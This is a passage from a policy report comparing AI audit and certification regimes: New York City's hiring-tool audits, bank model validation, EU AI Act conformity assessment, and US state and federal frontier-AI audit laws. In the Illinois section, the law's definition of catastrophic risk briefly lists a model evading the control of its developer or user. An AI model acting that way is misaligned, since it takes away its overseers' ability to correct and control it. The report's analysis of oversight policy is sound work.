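One possible explanation is that the law covers few tools. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, an employer that gives a software-generated CV score 40% of the weight, and the interview and experience 30% each, needs an audit. If it instead gave the interview 34% and the score and experience 33% each, it would not need one for the same software. Of the 26 employers that replied to the Cornell researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

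Those replies are weak evidence because each employer was judging its own case. The law provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that a tool falls outside it, and the city keeps no public register of audits. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was exempt. A narrow definition excludes some tools, and employers can use their discretion to exclude more by describing their hiring process in a way that puts a tool outside the law.

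The Comptroller's audit is the best evidence that weak enforcement also mattered. City staff found one problem among 32 companies, while state auditors applying the same law to the same companies found 17. The definition alone is unlikely to explain that difference. However, the 17 are only potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to give a rate for the whole city.

The city had also relied on complaints but received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When state auditors made 12 test calls to report a problem, staff sent only three to the right place. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because candidates seldom know that a tool has scored them, let alone how much weight the score carried. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has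 agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But *Null Compliance* points out that the law gives the department no power to demand records on its own initiative.

Employers with bad results also have a financial reason not to publish them. The highest fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio below 0.8 would help the people bringing it. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post the results even though the law covered their tool, so a narrow definition can't explain those cases.

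The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, possibly most, fall below that level. The employers that publish may be the ones with good results.

The definition probably exempts many employers, while weak enforcement lets others ignore the law at little risk. To count each group, the city would need every employer to declare its hiring tools, including those it considers exempt, which would give the city the kind of inventory bank examiners already have.

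### Why guidance bound banks more than a law bound employers

| | Banks under the 2011 guidance | Employers under Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the checking | Staff who did not build the model, then internal auditors and government examiners | An outside auditor hired by the employer |
| Which systems they check | Models in the bank's inventory | Tools that the employer decides the law covers |
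| What they look at | Design, data, accuracy and use | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race |
| What follows a bad result | Validators can require changes, and examiners can demand them | Nothing under this law, but possible claims under others |
| Who sees the result | The bank and its supervisors | Anyone who can find it on the employer's website |

Examiners' access explains the difference better than legal force does, since Local Law 144 carries fines and the bank guidance was only guidance. Examiners could ask for a bank's model inventory, pick a model and read its validation report, so a bank could not avoid scrutiny by staying silent. They would also return, because a bank deals with its supervisor for as long as it stays in business, and a poor rating can hold up a merger. The comparison is rough, since the evidence about banks comes from lawyers and bankers rather than from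 a count like the one in New York.

Banks also had a financial reason to check their models, because a bad credit model loses them money, whereas an employer may never notice the good candidates that a biased tool turned away. The April revision may show which motive mattered more to banks. If they now cut their validation teams, they were probably checking mainly to avoid criticism. If they keep the teams, self-interest was probably enough, at least for models that can lose them money.

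That self-interest protects customers less. The agencies define model risk in terms of financial harm, and a bank loses little when its model wrongly rejects a few good borrowers. Fair lending laws forbid discrimination, but a rejected applicant can't read the validation report to see how often the model makes such mistakes.

A rejected job candidate in New York can look for an audit. But the auditor usually has no direct access to the vendor's software or training data, so may be able to report that a tool favours men but not why. A bank's own validators could investigate the cause in a model the bank had built, but would have no duty to tell the public. A rule could combine some of the benefits of both approaches by requiring employers to keep an inventory, give an outside auditor access to it and to the vendor's records, and file the results with the city.

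## How does the European Union certify high-risk AI?

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires its provider (the company that develops it) to complete a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. In seven of the eight areas of use that the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Software that ranks job applicants falls in one of these seven areas, so its provider will be able to assess it alone, whereas New York City makes employers hire an outside auditor for such tools. Outside assessors are mainly for biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, whose own safety laws already require one.

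The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. They were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards and authorities they depend on were not ready.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

An AI system can be high-risk because it is used in one of the listed areas, which include biometrics, education, employment, access to credit and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. A notified body, which is an organisation that an EU country has designated for this work, carries out the assessment. It is usually a private company, and the provider pays it.

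In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026), Jacobs, Kuch and two colleagues, all of Germany's national accreditation body, worked out which procedure applies to which system.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams | The provider |
| Remote face recognition or emotion recognition | The provider, if it fully applies official standards that cover the requirements; otherwise a notified body |
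| Software that looks for disease in medical scans | A notified body, as the medical device rules already require |
| Some toys and boats with an AI safety component | The manufacturer, if it applies official standards for both the product and the AI; otherwise a notified body |

A provider that assesses itself has to check its quality system and technical file against the Act, sign a declaration and register the AI system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the file later and impose fines, but nobody outside the company has to read it before launch. Jacobs and colleagues write that self-assessment involves only one review of the quality system, whereas a notified body has to review it repeatedly.

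Like New York's employers, a provider can decide that the rules don't cover its system, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task and doesn't materially influence a decision. The EU requires the provider to register the system and write down its reasoning, which authorities may ask to see. But the 2026 amendment to the Act removed the summary of this reasoning from the register, so job applicants won't find it there.

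The product route covers only products that already need a third-party assessment, so if a product's own law exempts it from that assessment, its AI also falls outside the high-risk category. Jacobs and colleagues found that most custom-made medical devices are excluded for this reason, even software whose errors could kill a patient.

### One device, from technical file to CE mark

If the company that sells collapsed-lung detection software in the United States wants to launch it in Europe after August 2028, a notified body will have to assess it, because European device law requires this for software that informs a diagnosis. One procedure covers both that law and the AI Act.

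The company first looks for harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request that describe how to meet a legal requirement. They are voluntary, but authorities presume that a company that follows one meets the requirements it covers. The first for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, announced its publication in July. The standard gained legal effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

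The company then writes a technical file covering what the software is for, where the training images came from, what gaps the company found in them, how often the software errs and for which patients, what it logs, and how a radiologist can overrule it. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. EN 18286 can't set one either, because it applies to every sector. If the software misses one collapsed lung in ten, the company has to justify that rate with clinical evidence.

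The quality system is a company's procedures for tasks such as approving a new version or investigating a complaint. Device makers already have one and can add the AI Act's requirements to it.

Next, the notified body audits the quality system and examines the technical documentation. It can inspect the training and test data, and it must run its own tests if it finds the company's unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can examine the model's parameters. In principle, this gives it the white-box access that outside evaluators of frontier models have seldom had.

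Under the original Act, a notified body might examine some products without looking at the quality system. The Commission's draft amendment fixed this but deleted the passage on data and testing. Jacobs and colleagues objected, as did BSI (2026), a certification company whose Dutch arm is a notified body. The final text includes both the quality system review and the passage on data and testing.

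If the software passes, the notified body issues a certificate, the company signs a declaration of conformity, and the product can carry the CE mark. A four-digit number beside the mark identifies the notified body (2797 for BSI's Dutch arm). A self-assessed hiring tool will have the same mark without a number, and few buyers are likely to notice the difference.

The notified body continues to audit the quality system after the sale. A substantial change to the software requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning in use may change without one in ways the company described in the original file. This exception resembles the FDA's predetermined change control plans. Jacobs and colleagues warn manufacturers that a CE mark does not protect them from liability if the product turns out to be unsafe.

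### How a company becomes a notified body

A national government has to appoint an authority to receive applications before anyone can apply to be a notified body under the AI Act. The applicant shows, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body, that it is independent of the companies it will assess, can keep their data secure and has staff who understand AI. The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant has no accreditation.

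Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, which the 2026 amendment sorts by code. To assess the lung software, a notified body would need AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0204, for machine learning on images and video. Generative AI has a separate code, as do emerging technologies such as agents. Even a body with long experience of X-ray software would therefore need another code before it could assess a chatbot that advises patients.

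Governments were supposed to appoint their authorities by August 2, 2025, but *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. Some countries have still been slow to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Applicants in those countries have nowhere to send their applications. Germany's upper house, however, has cleared the country's implementing law, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, now wants the government to build up its supervisors quickly.

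### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the two bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. EN 18286 was still the only standard with legal effect at the time of the update.

Adam Leon Smith's newsletter attributes the delay partly to the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse committees in European standardisation. Some of the Act's requirements also have no counterpart in existing international work. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted a shortcut, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they publish it without a final vote and leave any comments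 for the next version. This saves time, but the first version may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The lack of standards affects providers differently. The maker of a hiring tool can still assess itself, but it has to work out what the Act's broad wording means. A face-recognition company cannot assess itself without standards and has to find a notified body. A device maker needs a notified body either way, but the review takes longer because the body has to judge the company's own methods rather than check them against a standard. The lack of standards therefore creates more work for notified bodies while governments are slow to designate them.

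### The medical device precedent

Notified bodies had to qualify again under stricter medical device rules, which the EU adopted in 2017 after a scandal over faulty breast implants from a certified manufacturer. A Commission survey reportedly counted 33,175 applications under the new rules by October 2025 but only 17,549 certificates. Manufacturers will have withdrawn some of the other 15,626 applications and filed others only recently, so not all of them are backlog. But capacity was so short that in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk. Many of the same bodies will still be finishing that work when the AI rules for products take effect in August 2028.

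Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects the AI Act to cause further bottlenecks and warns of "a failed implementation of the AI Act" in that sector. It thinks its members may need a completely new designation, and that the process might not open until early 2027. If designation then took a year, they would have about six months to assess new AI devices before the August 2028 deadline.

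These organisations have a commercial interest, because they sell the assessments that the Act requires and a simpler designation would save them money. BSI, for example, wants governments to treat an AI designation as an extension of the one it already has. But the EU itself postponed the rules because of delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities, which supports the warning about timing. The prediction of a bottleneck is less certain. AI devices on sale before August 2028 won't need an assessment under the AI Act until their design changes significantly, so the first wave may be smaller than the one in 2017.

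### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. According to the preamble, keeping the August 2026 date without standards, guidance and national authorities in place would have raised companies' costs too much.

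The Commission wanted to tie the starting dates to the availability of standards. BSI objected that companies could not plan, because the standards are voluntary and nobody knows when they will be ready. It also argued that any delay prolongs the public's lack of safeguards, and that uncertainty discourages notified bodies from hiring and training staff. BSI loses business when the rules start late, but its argument is still sound, and legislators adopted fixed dates.

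The case for delaying the rules is strongest where a provider needs a notified body. In August 2026, a face-recognition company could have been legally required to hire an assessor that no government had yet designated. The case is weaker for hiring tools and credit scores, because their providers assess themselves. American banks similarly validated their models for 15 years under guidance that left most of the details to them.

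A delay also exempts more systems, because the Act's rules generally do not apply to those already on the market when the rules take effect. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the tool's design. Vendors have a reason to launch early and to describe later changes as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

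Other changes are meant to speed up designation. A notified body for medical devices may be able to apply once for designation under both laws, but only if the device law provides for a joint application, and BSI pointed out that it doesn't. The amendment also lets existing notified bodies assess AI in their own sectors before they have an AI designation, if an authority has already checked their independence and their staff's competence. BSI doubts that its earlier competence check can count, because the check covered knowledge of medical devices and took place before the AI Act existed. The preamble limits this power to 18 months from July 27, 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules begin.

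The amendment removed machinery from the Act's ordinary product route, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. BSI opposed proposals to remove other products, including medical devices, from that route, and they remained on it. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where the law covering a product is already at least as protective as the AI Act, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice.

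### General-purpose models

When a company builds a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, into a medical device, a notified body assesses the device, but no notified body certifies the model itself. The model's developer must agree in writing what information and technical access it will give the device maker. This partly solves the hospital's problem of having to take the underlying model on trust, though how much depends on the agreement's terms.

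The model itself comes under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025. Developers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. All developers must document their models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require an outsider to do the testing.

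The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so developers may use this second exception often.

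The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. European Parliament Research notes that only a standard brings a presumption of conformity, although the Commission presents the two as comparable. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models. Developers that don't sign the code have to show compliance in another way.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need a certificate before release, so the Commission's role is closer to that of a bank examiner than a notified body.

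The 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems that developers build on their own models, with exceptions such as medical devices and critical infrastructure. Those that need a third-party assessment will mostly be biometric systems. The AI Office is responsible for these assessments but must have a notified body carry them out. The draft had made using a notified body optional, and BSI had asked for a more predictable role. BSI also wants notified bodies to do the technical assessments in the oversight of general-purpose AI, which would bring it new business. BSI is right that the AI Office was still building up its staff when it took on these duties.

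The two regimes can leave a gap. If a developer sells a hiring tool built on its own model, no independent assessor has to check before the sale whether the tool ranks women fairly. Outside evaluators may have tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the AI Office can investigate the tool after its release.

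## What do American audit laws require of AI developers?

No US federal law requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. The only state law that does is in Illinois, which will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California has passed two laws about auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license them. Bills are pending in Massachusetts and in Congress, and six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House. Some of these measures cover only whether a company did what it said it would do, while others cover whether what it did was enough to prevent a disaster.

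### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The bill had passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

The audit requirement covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The developer and its affiliates must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

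From January 1, 2028, such a company must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model's abilities are dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of using its models internally. The company sets its own thresholds and safeguards.

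A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition doesn't cover a language model that puts the wrong dose on a patient's medicine list, even if it makes the same mistake in a hundred hospitals. The audit may reassure the public about weapons and agents that evade control, but a hospital can't use it to check whether its drafting tool is accurate.

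The auditor can see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor then writes a report that covers:

- whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure;
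- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and how the company could improve its compliance;
- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have the power to do their job;
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself and may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version. The attorney general, who alone can sue under the act, may therefore know less about a company's failings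 than the auditor does. A bank examiner, by contrast, can read the bank's own validation records.

A company that skips the audit or fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Members of the public cannot sue under the act. The act sets no deadline for an auditor to finish, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

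### California and Virginia regulate the auditors

California's governor approved two bills on September 9, 2026. The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The statute, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law.

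AB 1405 does not require any company to have an audit. If a company has one, the auditor must give it a report that describes any deficiencies, suggests remedies where appropriate, and states what the auditor could not examine. The act does not require anyone to publish the report. It bars auditors from auditing their own work, among other independence rules. A registered auditor who breaks the rules can lose the registration and be referred to the attorney general. The act sets no fine and names no specific penalty for someone who audits without ever registering.

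Some summaries of the second law, SB 813, still describe an earlier version. That version would have created a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have written minimum standards for checking that a system met the law, and advanced standards for systems that went substantially beyond it. The chaptered text (the version that became law) doesn't create the commission, but the summary in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), on the same page as that text, still describes it.

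SB 813 instead gives the work to the Government Operations Agency. By January 1, 2028, the agency must write criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI. It must also decide how to suspend or remove them. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise it. Each IVO will report every year on its methods, funding and conflicts of interest. The act explicitly does not require companies to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. Legislators dropped a proposed liability shield, so an audit that follows a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle the case.

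Virginia has gone less far. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 directs the legislature's technology commission to study the licensing of independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. Legislators could consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

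| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Against what | The act's rules and the company's own framework | State law that applies to the AI system | No audit criteria yet; the agency will write criteria for choosing IVOs | None yet |
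| How often | Every year | Whenever a company buys one | No set interval | Not applicable |
| By whom | An independent third party with access to experts in frontier safety | A registered auditor | An IVO, if a company chooses to hire one | Licensed auditors, if a later law creates them |
| Who sees the report | The public and the state see a redacted copy | The company that was audited | The agency and legislature see each IVO's yearly report about itself | Not applicable |
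| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement | Loss of IVO status | None |
| Start | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | Criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Possible bill in early 2027 |

California has chosen to set up a register of auditors and a set of criteria before requiring any audits. Legislators will have both ready if they later make audits mandatory. Until then, developers would need another reason to get an audit, such as reassuring customers or preparing for the Illinois audit.

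### Keeping promises and being safe

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to test every new model on making biological weapons and to withhold any that scores above 80%. Its latest model scores 70%, the responsible executive signs the form, and the company releases it.

Illinois requires a compliance audit, in which the auditor compares the company's conduct with the law and with the company's own framework. The auditor finds the exam results, confirms that the company ran the test before the release and that the executive had the authority to stop the release, and so passes the company.

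In an adequacy audit, the assessor judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the company promised. The assessor might ask biologists to work with the model for a week and find that it can guide a novice through the hardest step, even though it got 30% of the exam wrong. In that case the company has kept its promise but still has a dangerous model, because its 80% threshold was too high. Conversely, a company that promised ten tests and ran nine has broken its framework, even though its model may be too weak to hurt anyone.

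Compliance audits have practical advantages. The criteria are written down, so two auditors who see the same evidence should reach similar conclusions. An auditor can find that a company skipped a test without having to decide how much risk society should accept. These audits also catch real failures, such as a release before safety tests have finished.

They can also reward companies for promising little. Under SB 315, a company that breaks its framework can face a penalty, so an undemanding framework carries less risk. The threat of a penalty also gives company lawyers a reason to keep promises too vague to verify. The law limits this somewhat. The published framework must cover all ten topics, and a company that materially changes it must publish a justification within 30 days, so critics can see when a promise gets weaker.

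The Illinois act also comes closer to a judgement of adequacy in two places. The framework must explain how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. If the company commits to such assessments, the auditor can check that they took place. The section that the auditor has to check also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who learned that a company had called its model harmless despite internal evidence of danger would have to consider whether the company had broken that rule. But reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so a company that made an honest and reasonable mistake about its safeguards would still pass.

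### Massachusetts would require both kinds

A Massachusetts proposal, part of an economic development bill known as the Mass Wins Act, would add adequacy audits. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, reports that the proposal includes a yearly compliance review similar to the one in Illinois. Outside organisations would also evaluate, independently of the developer's own guidelines, whether its models could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage.

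The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224*, a printed version of the proposal, would require an evaluation for each category of catastrophic risk. The developer would have to engage the evaluator within 30 days of publishing each of its risk reports and have an evaluation at least every 120 days, in addition to the audit. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop a company from developing AI.

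AI companies disagree about the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI prefers the Illinois model and warns that frequent reviews would delay the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compares the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months.

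The comparison is fair about the difference in effort, but a yearly car inspection can be quick because the manufacturer already had to meet federal safety standards when it designed the brakes. SB 315 sets no equivalent standard for a frontier model, so if nobody outside the company examines the model, the public has only the company's word that it is safe.

OpenAI's warning about delay is harder to assess. The clause in Senate No. 3224 ties the evaluation to the developer's risk report and doesn't itself require a company to wait for the findings before releasing a model. Evaluators would still take time from the company's safety staff, and a company might hold a model back if it expected bad publicity. If that model could find and fix security flaws, holding it back would delay those fixes.

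The proposal may not become law. Mendelsohn (2026) explains in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the state House passed its version of the bill on July 8 without rules for frontier AI, and that the Senate added them on July 24. Six legislators have been negotiating a joint text since July 30 and had not agreed on one by December 3. The session ends on January 5, 2027, and unfinished bills do not carry over. Governor Maura Healey, who would have to sign the bill, left the AI rules out of her first proposal.

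### The FRONTIER Act in Congress

The main federal proposal is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 after publishing a broader draft in June. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and issue transparency reports. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on July 23, and it was still there in early September.

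Coverage would depend partly on how much a company spends on AI research and development, according to a sponsor's statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Illinois uses revenue instead, so a laboratory that spent billions of its investors' dollars training a model but had few customers could avoid the Illinois audit and still meet a spending threshold.

The bill's supporters describe its checks in terms that could fit either kind of audit. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, refers to "independent assessments". In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill's "audit-and-disclosure infrastructure", which sounds more like Illinois's approach than Massachusetts's. If Congress takes the bill up, the crucial detail will be whether an auditor can call a company's safeguards inadequate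 when the company has followed its own rules.

### What California's SB 53 relies on

In 2025, California passed SB 53, the first state law on frontier developers. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that clause to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies face the strictest duties.

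New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, doesn't require audits either. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both California and New York. The reason they failed is less clear in New York than in California, where the committee recorded it. Companies may have resisted audits in both states, but the lopsided votes in Illinois a year later show that such opposition doesn't always succeed.

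SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Companies design their own risk management, publish a framework and report serious incidents, and government bodies can check what they say. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Ziosi (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, but that waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for writing better rules later and draws on the companies' expertise.

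The argument supports the "trust" part of "trust but verify" better than the "verify" part. If a company breaks its published framework, the public will probably find out only if an employee reports it or an official asks for the records. The report itself accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI. An auditor who visits every year would also produce evidence for legislators, including evidence about whether companies' disclosures are true.

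### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on frontier AI. Its four layers of protection are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding" and reports that it leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

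The accord originally had no timetable. In December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

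Under these deadlines, a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will check. The auditor could point out gaps in the draft standards, but it would then be reviewing rules it had helped to write.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence means, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise, one by giving a demanding evaluator months of access and the other by paying a friendly firm to examine a narrow question. A customer who read only that each had passed an independent assessment could not tell them apart. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that clearly state what the assessor left out.

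Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may assess could bring it business. The objection is still sound. The best reply is that a strict definition could exclude small research groups that have no auditing licence but are among the organisations that know frontier models best. Desai partly accepts this, and argues that an assessment needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals. The companies could help readers judge an audit, without excluding anyone, by publishing the auditor's name, the fee, the scope of the work and any other business they do with the auditor.

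According to Desai, the accord calls for outsiders to assess whether a company's controls work, which goes further than checking that the company followed its own procedures. In that respect it is more ambitious than the Illinois act. But Illinois can penalise a company that skips its audit, whereas the accord is voluntary, so the administration has no comparable power.

### Would audits cost too much?

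The smallest company that Illinois covers would have revenue just above $500 million. A $1 million audit, which is Brundage and colleagues' minimum estimate for their second assurance level, would cost it about 0.2% of revenue. If the company also had to pay for three evaluations a year in Massachusetts at the same price, the total would be about 0.8%. Staff time would add to this, but the fees are not a strong objection for companies of this size.

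Small developers could not absorb such costs as easily. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for them, it will leave gaps in the market. The thresholds in Illinois, and those planned in the FRONTIER Act, are meant to spare these companies. They could still face some pressure if large customers began to expect audits from all their suppliers.

In Illinois, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about the price of a second-level audit, so a company that cared only about money might save little by complying in the first year. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations, which makes repeated refusal more expensive, and the bad publicity would probably cost a large developer more than either penalty.

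### Are the standards ready?

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, describes AI assessment as an open technical and policy problem. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are "notoriously difficult" to build, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist yet for frontier AI. If legislators require audits too soon, companies may pay for certificates that mean little.

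Illinois's audits don't start until 2028, which gives the field roughly a year and a half to prepare, by MultiState's calculation. They are also compliance audits, which depend less on the science of evaluation, since an auditor can check whether a company ran a promised test without knowing whether it was the best test available. General auditing standards already cover much of that work, such as sampling records and testing controls.

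The objection has more force in Massachusetts, where evaluators would have to judge the danger itself. Two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model makes a biological attack more likely, and the public would see both conclusions. But the state could not use either conclusion to halt development, so a mistaken evaluation would do less damage than a mistaken refusal to license a product. Evaluators would also improve their methods by using them on real models. Hammond makes a related argument for the FRONTIER Act, that independent verifiers can adapt as fast as the technology while fixed rules cannot. However, verifiers can adapt only if the law lets them choose their methods, which makes their results harder to compare.

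### Conflicting state and federal rules

Companies and their lawyers also complain about having to satisfy different rules in different states. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues call the state laws "an emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Fowler says that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act addressed this by combining audits with preemption, under which federal rules displace state ones. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' reasons for the draft.

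Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois "substantially harmonized" and argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. A company can write one framework for all three states and have an auditor check it for Illinois. Massachusetts would break this pattern by mandating evaluations that no other state requires.

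SB 315 also provides for a future federal law. If federal rules on incident reporting and independent audits are at least roughly as strict as the Illinois rules, the state can designate them. A developer that follows them then counts as complying in Illinois and doesn't need a second audit. If Congress required a weaker audit and left state laws in place, developers would have to meet both sets of requirements. If Congress also preempted the state laws, developers would follow only the federal rules, and the Illinois audit requirement could end before any company had completed an audit under it.

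## Who is qualified to audit AI?

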